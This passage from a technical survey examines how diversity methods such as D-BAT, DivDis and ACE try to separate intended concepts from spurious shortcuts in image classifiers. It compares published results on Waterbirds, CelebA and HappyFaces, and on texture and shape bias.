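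Methods that reweight the training pictures did badly again, with 26.5% for JTT and 47.1% for Group DRO. Group DRO was probably doing little better than guessing, since its average accuracy was only 55.6%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that removing the two mismatched groups from the training set lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 27.6%, which shows how much the method depends on mismatched examples.

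### The same methods without pretraining

Lee and colleagues started from a ResNet50 already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. Benoit and colleagues trained D-BAT and DivDis with and without this *pretraining*. As on CIFAR-10, they measured each head's agreement score using new networks that started from random weights.

| Labeling | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
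|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.84 | 100% |
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| D-BAT, pretrained | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, pretrained | 0.86 | 81.3% |

The pretrained DivDis result is close to that of Lee and colleagues. Without pretraining, the same method loses more than 50 points, although its answers are slightly easier for a new network to learn consistently. Pretraining therefore changes which regular pattern the heads learn without making them more regular.

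The agreement scores are slightly inflated because the classes are unbalanced. Two networks that each labeled a random 22% of the pictures as waterbirds would agree on about 66% of all the pictures. The scores of 0.89 and 0.91 are well above that, so the heads trained without pretraining were not answering at random.

The heads didn't learn to classify by the bird but, as on CIFAR-10, the published scores don't show what they learned instead. A worst-group accuracy of 25% or 29% could come from a head that relies mostly on the background, one that relies on some third property of the scene, or one that predicts "landbird" too often.

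### Why pretraining may make the bird easy to find

One explanation is that a pretrained network already has features that detect the bird. The bird may then be the next-easiest cue after the background, so simplicity bias would lead the second head to the intended concept.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) provide direct evidence for this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet50 networks in the ordinary way on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background.

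| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary test pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the backgrounds match | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All match | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third row matters most. The network was trained without mismatched pictures and did badly on them, but with the background removed it classified the birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. It had kept and was using information about the bird, but the background usually outweighed that information.

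Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's class scores for a picture are roughly the sum of its scores for the background alone and for the bird alone. Suppose a forest adds 5 points to "landbird" and a gull adds 3 points to "waterbird". The network then classifies a gull in a forest as a landbird, but it classifies the same gull correctly on a plain grey background. A second head could get both pictures right by giving the background less weight, without learning anything new about birds.

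In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this idea by refitting only the last layer of a trained network, using held-out pictures with equal numbers from all four groups. For a network trained in the ordinary way on the standard dataset, this raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%. For one trained with Group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% before refitting and 90% after. They conclude that Group DRO mainly improves how the last layer weights the features and does little to improve the features themselves.

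A network trained on balanced backgrounds reaches about 92%, so DivDis's 82.4% is about ten points below what this kind of network can do. DivDis does better than the network trained only on birds against grey, whose accuracy falls to 75.2% on real backgrounds. A head can rely on the bird and still lose 20 points because the scenery is unfamiliar.

Without pretraining, the network would have to learn what waterbirds look like from about a thousand examples, and the background alone predicts the correct label for all of them. A second head would then be much more likely to use some other property of the scene.

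Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a small network from random weights on joined pictures whose halves were completely correlated. The network's answers followed the easy digit, but the researchers could still recover clothing, or a harder pair of digits, from its internal features with high accuracy. They could not do this nearly as well for cars and trucks, where the gap in difficulty is largest.

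The success on Waterbirds may therefore not extend to images unlike those used in pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues point out that satellite images and chest X-rays do not resemble ImageNet photographs, so a network has to learn the relevant features from the new data. A diverse head would then have to learn the intended concept, which is harder than reweighting one the network already represents.

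For newer pretrained networks, the bird may be an easier cue than the background. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped Waterbirds from one of its tests because DinoV2, ViT and SigLIP did not seem to pick up the dataset's spurious correlation. It does not explain why they didn't. If the bird is the easiest cue for these models, the first head will find it and a second head will have to find something else. Success on Waterbirds would then be weak evidence that diversity overcomes simplicity bias.

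### Networks that fail despite strong ImageNet scores

Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds-CC. Eight used ImageNet, with its labels (supervised) or without them (self-supervised). If only pretraining mattered, any good pretrained network should work. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the first and second D-BAT models and for the better of two DivDis heads.

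| Starting point | Ordinary training (first D-BAT model) | Second D-BAT model | Better DivDis head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, random weights | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ViT, random weights | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| ResNet50, self-supervised (SwAV) | 7.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| ResNet50, self-supervised (SimCLRv2) | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| ResNet50, self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
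| ViT, self-supervised (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT, self-supervised (Dino) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50, supervised, trained to resist small disturbances | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% |
| ResNet50, supervised | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT, supervised | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

D-BAT loses 10.5 points and DivDis loses 21.1 when they move from the best starting point to the second best. Benoit and colleagues found similar gaps, of 17.3 and 14.8 points, on Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday object. They trained on product photographs and clip art and tested on real-world photographs. The best starting point there was the supervised ViT, which was a poor choice for DivDis on birds.

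Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because changes in the set-up can evidently move a result by about ten points in either direction. The supervised ResNet50 scores 67.7% with D-BAT and 70.5% with DivDis in the table, but 59.1% and 81.3% in the agreement-score experiment.

ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a network will work with DivDis. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning but reached only 38.9% with DivDis. The Dino network ranked third on ImageNet and reached 11.2%.

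The Dino result looks more like failed training than a preference for the wrong cue. On Office-Home, DivDis scored 10.3% with the same pretrained network, while ordinary training scored 55.5%. A head that does so much worse than an ordinary classifier has probably not learned the task properly. With this network, the second D-BAT model reached 47.6% on Waterbirds-CC, compared with 9.2% for the first. The network can therefore learn to use the bird at least some of the time, so the DivDis failure doesn't show that it couldn't detect the bird.

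The supervised ViT's low score with DivDis on Waterbirds-CC is harder to explain. Training worked on Office-Home, where the model scored 70.7%, but on Waterbirds-CC its better head scored 22.7%, below the 33.1% of ordinary training. The second D-BAT model reached 57.2% starting from the same weights, so whether a second head finds the bird depends on the diversity method as well as the starting features. Perhaps the ViT's features give DivDis several other ways to make its heads independent, but we can't tell from worst-group accuracy.

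The self-supervised ResNet50 networks fit the explanation better. They have the same architecture as the supervised one and learned from the same photographs, but two of the three stayed below 25% with both methods. ImageNet's labels distinguish dozens of bird species, including pelicans and albatrosses, so a network trained on them has to represent the differences between species whatever the background. A network trained without labels may devote more of its features to the scene. The result seems to depend mainly on whether pretraining made the type of bird easy to read from the features, which a network's overall ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure.

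### Two heads or five

If the second head doesn't classify by the bird, a third or fourth might. Benoit and colleagues tested this with the second-best starting point for each method and dataset, which left room to improve. The table shows worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home.

| Dataset and method | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
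| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT (supervised ViT), best head | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT, newest head | 57.1% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 44.5% |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis (MoCo-v2), best head | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT (MAE), best head | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT, newest head | 61.9% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Office-Home, DivDis (supervised ResNet50), best head | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

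The extra heads barely improve the results. The largest gain is 2.3 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 10.3 points with two heads and 6.0 with three. On Waterbirds-CC, the later D-BAT heads are about 12 points worse than the second one, so they aren't gradually learning to use the bird.

With only two classes, D-BAT's loss gives a third head little guidance. If the first head follows the background and the second follows the bird, they predict opposite classes on a mismatched picture, so the third head must agree with one of them. The penalty therefore hardly depends on the third head's predictions on mismatched pictures, which is where a new cue would have to show up. On matched pictures the third head could disagree with both, but those pictures look like the training data, whose labels it has to fit.

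DivDis avoids this problem because three heads can be independent of one another. However, its best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC fell as Benoit and colleagues increased the number of heads towards 64, even with the supervised ResNet50. They suspect that training no longer minimises the diversity term well with more than about eight heads, because the term averages over every pair. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead. The drop in accuracy may therefore be partly due to poor optimisation, and it doesn't prove that the pictures contain no more usable cues.

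### Recovering the bird better than the background

Daniels and colleagues found that ordinary training on completely correlated Waterbirds favoured the background, but the DivDis heads recovered the bird more accurately than the background. If heads simply took the easiest cues first, one DivDis head should have followed the background closely and the other should have followed the bird less well. They point out that the labels support both cues equally, so nothing in the labeled pictures explains the difference.

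Part of the explanation may be DivDis's balance term, which pushes each head's share of "waterbird" answers towards the share in the training labels, about 23%. Waterbirds make up 22% of the validation pictures, but water backgrounds make up 50%. A perfect bird head therefore has a balance penalty of almost zero, while a perfect background head has a penalty of

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.232}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.768}\approx 0.17.$$

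Lee and colleagues gave this term a weight of 10, which raises the penalty to about 1.7. A head that is undecided about every labeled picture has a cross-entropy of only 0.69. The term thus discourages an accurate background head but not an accurate bird head. It provides useful information about the intended concept, because the proportion of water scenes changes between the two datasets while the proportion of waterbirds hardly does.

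But the hint isn't essential, since DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.5% without the balance term in Lee and colleagues' experiments, compared with 82.4% with it. Joint training may also matter, because it doesn't reserve one head for the ordinary solution. The order in which ordinary training favors the cues doesn't reliably predict how well diverse heads will recover them.

Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, where 5% of the labeled pictures are mismatched. They first trained both heads on the bird labels. They then repeated the experiment with background labels for the second head, to see how well it could learn the background from direct labels. "ACE 0.1" and "ACE 0.5" use different lower bounds on the mix rate. The bird and background columns give average accuracy, and the worst-group columns give worst-group accuracy for the bird.

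| Method | Bird labels only: bird | Background | Worst group | Bird and background labels: bird | Background | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% | – | – | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% | 89.6% | 91.8% | 50.3% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 66.9% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 87.9% | 89.7% | 54.3% |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 75.6% |

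The few mismatched examples reverse the preference of ordinary training, which now follows the bird much more than the background. The background becomes harder for a diverse pair of heads to recover. A head that uses only the background also misclassifies the mismatched labeled pictures, which now raises its training loss.

ACE 0.5 recovers both cues from the bird labels alone. Its background accuracy is 90.7%, about four points below its accuracy with background labels. This is good evidence that the second head has learned the background rather than some unrelated way to disagree with the first head. DivDis reaches 72.9% on the background without background labels and 92.4% with them, so its low score without them can't be explained by the backgrounds being hard to classify.

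D-BAT does badly with bird labels alone, and its bird accuracy has a standard deviation of 19.4 points across runs. Daniels and colleagues suggest that its first model learns a mixture of bird and background. Training the first model on background labels makes it a cleaner background classifier for the second model to disagree with, and bird accuracy rises to 89.6%.

Lee and colleagues report considerably better DivDis results on ordinary Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 85.6% when they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy and 81.0% when they chose them by average accuracy. JTT fell from 86.7% to 62.5% under the same change. Daniels and colleagues chose the DivDis settings without target labels, which may explain some of the gap between their 67.7% and these figures.

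### Separating bird and background inside one network

The information for a bird head and a background head can also exist in different parts of a single classifier. Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, looked for this separation in the *attention heads* of a vision transformer. An attention head is a component that selects which patches of the picture to combine, not a classifier. The network merges the outputs of several attention heads before it gives an answer.

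In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer on ordinary Waterbirds and then switched off all but one attention head, keeping the one that did best on labeled validation images from the new distribution. Without further training, this pruning raised accuracy on the new distribution from 83.4% to 85.7%, which suggests that some attention heads depend less on the background than others. However, the gain is small, and the pruned result has a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

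Nicolicioiu and colleagues then added a penalty that makes the attention heads respond to different aspects of the input. It works like the gradient penalty used on the collages, but compares attention heads within one network, patch by patch. It penalises pairs of heads whose gradients point in similar or opposite directions.

The penalty alone hardly helped, giving 83.9% accuracy, but adding pruning raised it to 88.0%. Pruning adds about four points after diversity training and about two without it, which would be expected if the penalty had separated the cues more cleanly. These are average accuracies on data with some mismatched training examples, so they aren't comparable with the worst-group results on Waterbirds-CC.

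The evidence that attention heads specialise comes mainly from images that join a digit to a photograph. Nicolicioiu and colleagues scored every head on both cues in these images and found that heads good at one tended to be poor at the other, especially after diversity training. They don't give the same breakdown for Waterbirds, where the only evidence that heads split between bird and background is the gain from pruning.

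## Faces: hair colour, gender, smiles and printed words

The usual test on faces uses CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labeled for 40 attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". The classifier has to decide whether a person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, because very few of the men are blond. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) counts 1,387 blond men among about 162,000 training faces, or 0.85%. This setup is nearly the reverse of Waterbirds, where the intended concept was a kind of animal and the shortcut was mostly scenery.

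Hair colour is a low-level cue because a patch of hair is enough to identify it. Gender is harder to recognise. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls it arguably the most complex of the shortcuts it examines, and predicts that networks will therefore exploit it less. Yet Daniels and colleagues found that networks trained in the ordinary way on faces where hair colour and gender always agree relied more on gender than on hair colour. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that ordinary classifiers trained on the usual dataset often classify fewer than half of the blond men correctly.

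### Low-level, easy and unintended

"Low-level", "easy to learn" and "unintended" describe different properties of a cue, although people often treat them as the same and they coincide in the digit-and-photograph pictures. Whether a cue is low-level depends on what a classifier has to detect in the picture. Whether it is easy to learn depends on the network, its pretraining and the other cues available. Whether it is unintended depends only on what somebody wants the classifier for.

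| Task | Cue | Low-level? | Does ordinary training favour it? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or truck, joined to a digit | Digit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Digit with one faint added pixel | Pixel | Yes | No, with SGD | No |
| Blond or not | Hair colour | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blond or not | Gender | Probably not | Yes | No |

The last column can change even when the pictures stay the same. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) uses smiling as the CelebA task and hair colour as the shortcut. A head that relies on hair colour would be a failure there, but a success in an experiment where hair colour is the task.

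One possible reason gender is easier for a network than hair colour is that many cues indicate gender, including lipstick, beards, hair length and face shape. Together they provide a strong signal from many parts of the picture, and some of them are themselves low-level. A head that scores well on the gender labels may be relying on long hair or red lips.

Hair colour in CelebA is correlated with other visible features. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) counts 13,889 people with wavy hair among the 29,983 blond people in the dataset, or 46%, compared with 29% of everyone else. More than 8% of people who aren't blond are bald or wear a hat, compared with almost no blond people. Short hair also seems to be more common among people with darker hair, although CelebA has no label for length and the paper relies on visual inspection. *DDB* (2025) treats length and waviness as further shortcuts and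 generates extra faces to balance them. So a second head that has to avoid gender could use hair volume or waves instead of colour.

Finding out which cue the second head uses is harder for faces than for collages, where one could replace a tile. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) points out that gender and hairstyle are entangled in real faces, and uses an image-editing model to change a person's apparent gender while keeping the hair colour. Such edits could also test a diverse head, provided the editing model doesn't change the length or waviness of the hair.

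### Four pairs of attributes

Lee and colleagues built four versions of CelebA, each with a different pair of completely correlated attributes. None uses the usual pair, hair colour and gender. The table gives their reported worst-group accuracy on the intended attribute. For DivDis, it gives the accuracy of the better of two heads.

| Intended concept | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
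|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | Wearing lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

(The table leaves out JTT because the paper gives two different results for it on the same pairs. For the first pair, one is 51.2% and the other is 26.5%, which is also its Waterbirds score.)

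DivDis wins on three pairs, beating ordinary training by 50 points on makeup and lips. It loses on wavy hair and high cheekbones, where its average accuracy is also lower than that of ordinary training (80.6% against 87.0%).

The results of ordinary training help to explain the loss. Its worst-group accuracy was 71.9%, so its predictions matched the hair label on at least 71.9% of the faces in each mismatched group. Waves are a texture spread over much of the picture, while high cheekbones are a subtle matter of shape, so the intended cue was also the low-level, easy one. Simplicity bias already favoured the intended cue, which left little for a second head to add. It's less clear why the better DivDis head was worse than an ordinary classifier. Perhaps training the heads to be independent made both rely somewhat less on the hair, since they share a feature extractor.

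For the first pair, the predictions from ordinary training matched the shape of the mouth on at least 57% of the faces in each mismatched group, so the classifier was using a mixture of cues that leaned towards the intended concept. One might expect it to rely mostly on lipstick instead, since lipstick is largely a local colour cue.

Lee and colleagues don't report how well either head predicts the shortcut, so the 85.6% doesn't show whether the other head relies on lipstick. CelebA would allow a much better check than most datasets, since one could score both heads on all 40 attributes.

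### The ordinary dataset, with a few blond men

DivDis does much worse on CelebA with its usual labels, where the correlation is incomplete. The table shows each method's worst-group accuracy when researchers choose its settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires gender labels, and when they choose them by average accuracy, which doesn't.

| Method | Settings chosen by worst group | Settings chosen by average |
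|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that DivDis performs just as well without the gender labels. This is an advantage, because someone who doesn't know about the shortcut won't have them. But 55.0% is a poor result, 26 points below what JTT can reach on the same faces.

The make-up of the data may explain this. The training set contains many dark-haired women, so gender alone doesn't fit the labels. Answering "blond" only for blond women does fit them, except on blond men, who are just 0.85% of the training set. The unlabeled faces presumably have almost the same make-up. If so, this rule and the correct one differ on only about 1% of them, so the diversity term has very few faces on which to separate the heads. Two heads that both fit the labels must then agree on nearly every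 face, so they can't be close to independent.

Some of the errors may also come from wrong labels. *SpurLens* describes the hair-colour labels as noisy and gives examples that people would also find ambiguous. Because there are so few blond men, a few wrong labels can noticeably change the worst-group score. But JTT's 81.1% shows that label noise can't account for most of the gap.

### Why average accuracy says little here

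Benoit and colleagues went back to hair colour and gender, made them completely correlated in the labeled faces, and varied the mix rate of the unlabeled ones. Their results are average accuracies on hair colour:

| Mix rate of the unlabeled faces | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

D-BAT again does best at a mix rate of 1.0 and DivDis-Seq at 0.5, for the same reasons as with the digit-and-photograph pictures. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the pattern extends to a larger, more realistic dataset. The order matches, but the differences between the top two rows are under 2 points, compared with up to 30 for digits and photographs. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of what these heads learned.

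Daniels and colleagues list the make-up of the target faces. At a mix rate of 0.5, 49% are dark-haired women and 1% are blond men. Their figures for each attribute separately imply that another 37% are dark-haired men and 13% are blond women. On faces in these proportions, simple rules would score as follows:

| Rule | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer by hair colour | 100% | 100% |
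| Answer "blond" only for blond women | 99% | 0% |
| Never answer "blond" | 86% | 0% |
| Answer "blond" for everyone except dark-haired men | 51% | 0% |
| Answer "blond" for every woman | 50% | 0% |

The second rule misclassifies every blond man and still gets 99%. If the test faces of Benoit and colleagues had similar proportions, their best result, 86.1%, is about what a program would get by never answering "blond". The heads surely learned more than that, because they had to fit labels that include many blond women. But the average doesn't show whether they could recognise a blond man. The gaps of 1.8 and 1.3 points between the top two rows are too large to come from blond men alone, so they must come mostly from the other groups.

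The imbalance also shifts the best mix rate for DivDis. If 86% of faces have dark hair and 38% are men, independent cues would disagree on

$$0.86\times0.62+0.14\times0.38\approx0.59$$

of the faces, so at a mix rate of 0.5 hair colour and gender are still slightly dependent. Changing the mix rate changes the shares of men and of dark-haired people too. In the figures of Daniels and colleagues, the two cues become independent at a mix rate of about 0.75, which Benoit and colleagues did not test.

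ACE had to be changed because there were so few blond men. With a batch of 64 faces and a lower bound of 0.5, its basic form would look for 16 dark-haired women and 16 blond men. An average batch contains fewer than one blond man, so the heads would be trained to treat about 15 other people as blond men. Daniels and colleagues therefore pooled the two groups and took the 32 strongest disagreements in either direction. Pooling worked better on the unbalanced datasets, including CelebA, and worse on the balanced ones, so someone with a new dataset would have to guess which case applies.

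With DivDis, the heads recovered hair colour more accurately than gender, although ordinary training favours gender. This is the same surprise as on Waterbirds, and the balance term may again partly explain it. If the labeled faces are dark-haired men and blond women in the proportions above, about 26% of them are blond. A perfect hair-colour head predicts "blond" for 14% of the target faces and a perfect gender head for 62%, which gives balance penalties of about 0.04 and 0.29. The term therefore favours hair colour, but only because the share of women changes more between the two sets than the share of blond people.

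### HappyFaces

CelebA's designers collected attributes for general use, and researchers later picked out pairs. Aligned AI, a company whose staff helped to develop ACE, built a dataset specifically for *concept extrapolation*, the problem of carrying a concept over to data where the things that used to accompany it come apart. Daniels and colleagues split this problem into two steps. The first is to learn one head for each of $F$ concepts that fit the labels, which means making the total error

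$$\sum_{i=1}^{F}\Pr\big[\hat y_i(x)\neq C_{\pi(i)}(x)\big]$$

small on the target data. Here $\hat y_i$ is the answer of head $i$, and $\pi$ matches each head to one of the concepts $C_1,\dots,C_F$. The second step is to choose the head that has the intended concept. To compute the error, someone has to have written down the list of concepts.

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, a dataset in which every picture shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word HAPPY or SAD printed on it. The labeled set contains only smiling faces marked HAPPY and unsmiling faces marked SAD, so a classifier could use either the expression or the word. The unlabeled set contains all four combinations. The validation set has equal numbers of each combination, and Aligned AI withheld a similar test set.

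An ordinary network might well classify by the word, which is more prominent than the expression. That would be right for a program meant to extract text but wrong for one meant to recognise emotions, so the benchmark requires two classifiers, one for each cue, and scores both. This is a considerable improvement on the CelebA results, because a second head that had learned some other feature of the face would visibly fail the expression test.

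The benchmark has two measures. One is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test pictures right. The other is the average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30%, scaled so that a perfect method scores 1. Both measures favour methods that need few conflicting pictures, because a deployed system may receive only a handful before it has to act.

Aligned AI compared DivDis with two versions of its own method, one of them tuned for low mix rates. The best published performance was 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and the best average over the range of mix rates was 0.903. Aligned AI counts only performance above 0.75 as meaningful. For example, two heads that both read the word would get 100% on words and 50% on expressions, for an average of 75%. The 0.903 average is about 61% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because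 the range includes a mix rate of 0.

In the comments, one reader described a simple method that sorts the unlabeled pictures into four clusters without using any labels, then finds the two clusters that also occur in the labeled set. One of these must be "happy" and the other "sad". Calling one of the remaining two clusters happy and the other sad gives one classifier, and swapping those labels gives the second. The reader didn't expect this to win, since the clustering step ignores the labels, but it shows how much of the solution can be inferred from the task's format. The method works because there are exactly two cues with two values each. Three such cues would produce eight clusters, six of them without labels, and 64 ways to label those six, of which only three follow a single cue.

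Another reader asked how to stop people from cropping the pictures so that one classifier sees only the text and the other only the face. The answer was to ask them not to, since cropping uses their own knowledge of what the features are. The reader who had proposed clustering replied that a customer buying a safety system would want it to contain such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed that engineers should use what they know, but said it meant the dataset as a toy model of a tool that detects when correlated features stop being correlated in a system already in use.

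The discussion also led to a plan for a hackathon and a suggestion to run it at mix rates of 50% and 10%. EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), a competition on the same kind of problem, opened that January and used the chest drains in X-rays to explain why the problem matters.

### Red and blue bars

Aligned AI also demonstrated ACE on faces with a much simpler shortcut. The labeled pictures showed smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue bar. A solid block of colour in a fixed place is about as easy a cue as one can design, and much easier than a smile. The company announced that ACE had separated the two cues, and presented this as evidence that the method can overcome even quite strong simplicity bias.

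The announcement described the result without giving each head's accuracy, so it is hard to judge how complete the separation was. The result is at least plausible, because the digit-and-photograph pictures also paired a very easy cue with a harder one, and a second head learned the harder one.

A reader asked how the method could work without much pretraining or specialist knowledge, and how anyone could know that the heads had separated smiling from colour. According to the reply, the method needs neither, and one can check the separation by running the heads on frowning faces with a red bar and smiling faces with a blue one.

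This is the right kind of test, but the two swapped combinations aren't enough. A head that had inverted the colour rule would classify every swapped picture correctly without using the face, and only the original combinations would reveal the inversion. A head that passes on all four combinations must be using something in the face, though that could still be a low-level cue such as the white of the teeth.

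The check also depends on knowing about the bar. Aligned AI drew the bar, so it could easily produce a smiling face with the wrong colour underneath. A hospital that had not noticed a drain in its X-rays would not know which pictures to make. If its second head disagreed with the first, the hospital would not have two known cues to compare the heads with.

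## Texture, style and unlabeled images from another source

If the first head recognises cats by their outline, the second might use their fur, which a network can detect in any small patch of the picture. Many researchers believe that networks favour texture anyway. That belief comes largely from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image networks, on pictures that mix two classes. The researchers made these pictures, such as a cat covered in elephant skin, with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another. A network that answers "elephant" rather than "cat" has followed the texture instead of the shape.

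They made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 categories, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks recognised separately. Both people and networks often gave answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among the remaining answers, VGG-16's matched the texture in 82.8% of cases, ResNet-50's in 77.9%, GoogLeNet's in 68.8% and AlexNet's in 57.1%. People's answers matched the shape in 95.9%.

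The networks could also learn shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images followed the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the ordinary photographs. Classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs doesn't require learning shape. A version of ResNet-50 limited to patches 9 pixels wide had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of repainted ones.

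### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflict pictures were a poor test. The textures also carried colour and small shapes (a "bottle texture", for example, is a picture of many bottles). The texture covered the whole picture, while the shape covered only part of it. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

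They removed one cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy was left. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the blocks. A 3×3 grid mainly breaks up the outline of the whole object, while a 6×6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. To reduce texture, they applied a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and to remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals, for 800 pictures in 16 categories.

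| | Shuffled, 3×3 | Shuffled, 6×6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance considerably. Comparing the 80% with the 28% exaggerates the difference because, by the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between blocks.

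But the 28% is hard to reconcile with a network that needs only texture. Each block in the 6×6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so the fur inside it is intact, yet the network fails on most of these pictures. The network limited to 9-pixel patches shows that it is possible to classify many photographs from tiny patches, but not that an ordinary network does so. The conflict pictures measure which cue determines the answer when two cues conflict, while the shuffled pictures measure which cue a network needs. A network could need local shape and still answer "elephant" when wrinkled skin covers the whole picture.

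The cues an ordinary network already uses affect what a second head is likely to find. If the network used only texture, the second head would have to find something else, and shape would be a natural candidate. But if it uses local shape, texture is still available, and the second head could use that instead.

The cues a network relies on also depend on the type of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture, ResNet50, on different collections, the networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for satellite and aerial images were the most dependent on texture, and those for medical images depended more on colour. The medical and satellite networks started from random weights, so ImageNet pretraining can't explain the difference.

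### Coarse and fine detail

Simplicity bias need not favour fine texture. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP models, which learn from pictures and their captions. They split each picture into bands, from coarse content, such as broad areas of light and colour, to progressively finer detail. They then blended one band from a second picture into the first and measured how much the model's class scores changed. They defined simplicity bias as the sensitivity to coarse content divided by the sensitivity to the finest detail.

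One experiment used a smoother activation function to strengthen the simplicity bias. In a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the ratio of sensitivity to coarse content over sensitivity to fine detail rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Sensitivity to coarse content hardly changed (3.28 to 3.22), while sensitivity to fine detail fell from 2.06 to 1.33. The measure assumes that coarse content is simple, so it can't prove that networks prefer simple features. The experiment shows that smoothing a network's response mostly reduces its sensitivity to fine detail.

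A stronger bias helped with some tasks and hurt with others. At the best overall setting, the network's accuracy on a newly collected set of CIFAR-10-style pictures rose from 90.2% to 92.3%, but its accuracy against a standard adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes designed to cause errors, fell from 41.2% to 26.6%. The best bias for photographs of wild animals was milder than for CIFAR-10, perhaps because the photographs contain more useful detail.

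Coarse content includes an object's outline, but also the colour of the sky and the layout of the background. A second head biased towards coarse content could therefore ignore a cat's fur but rely on the background instead of the cat's shape.

### The missing experiment

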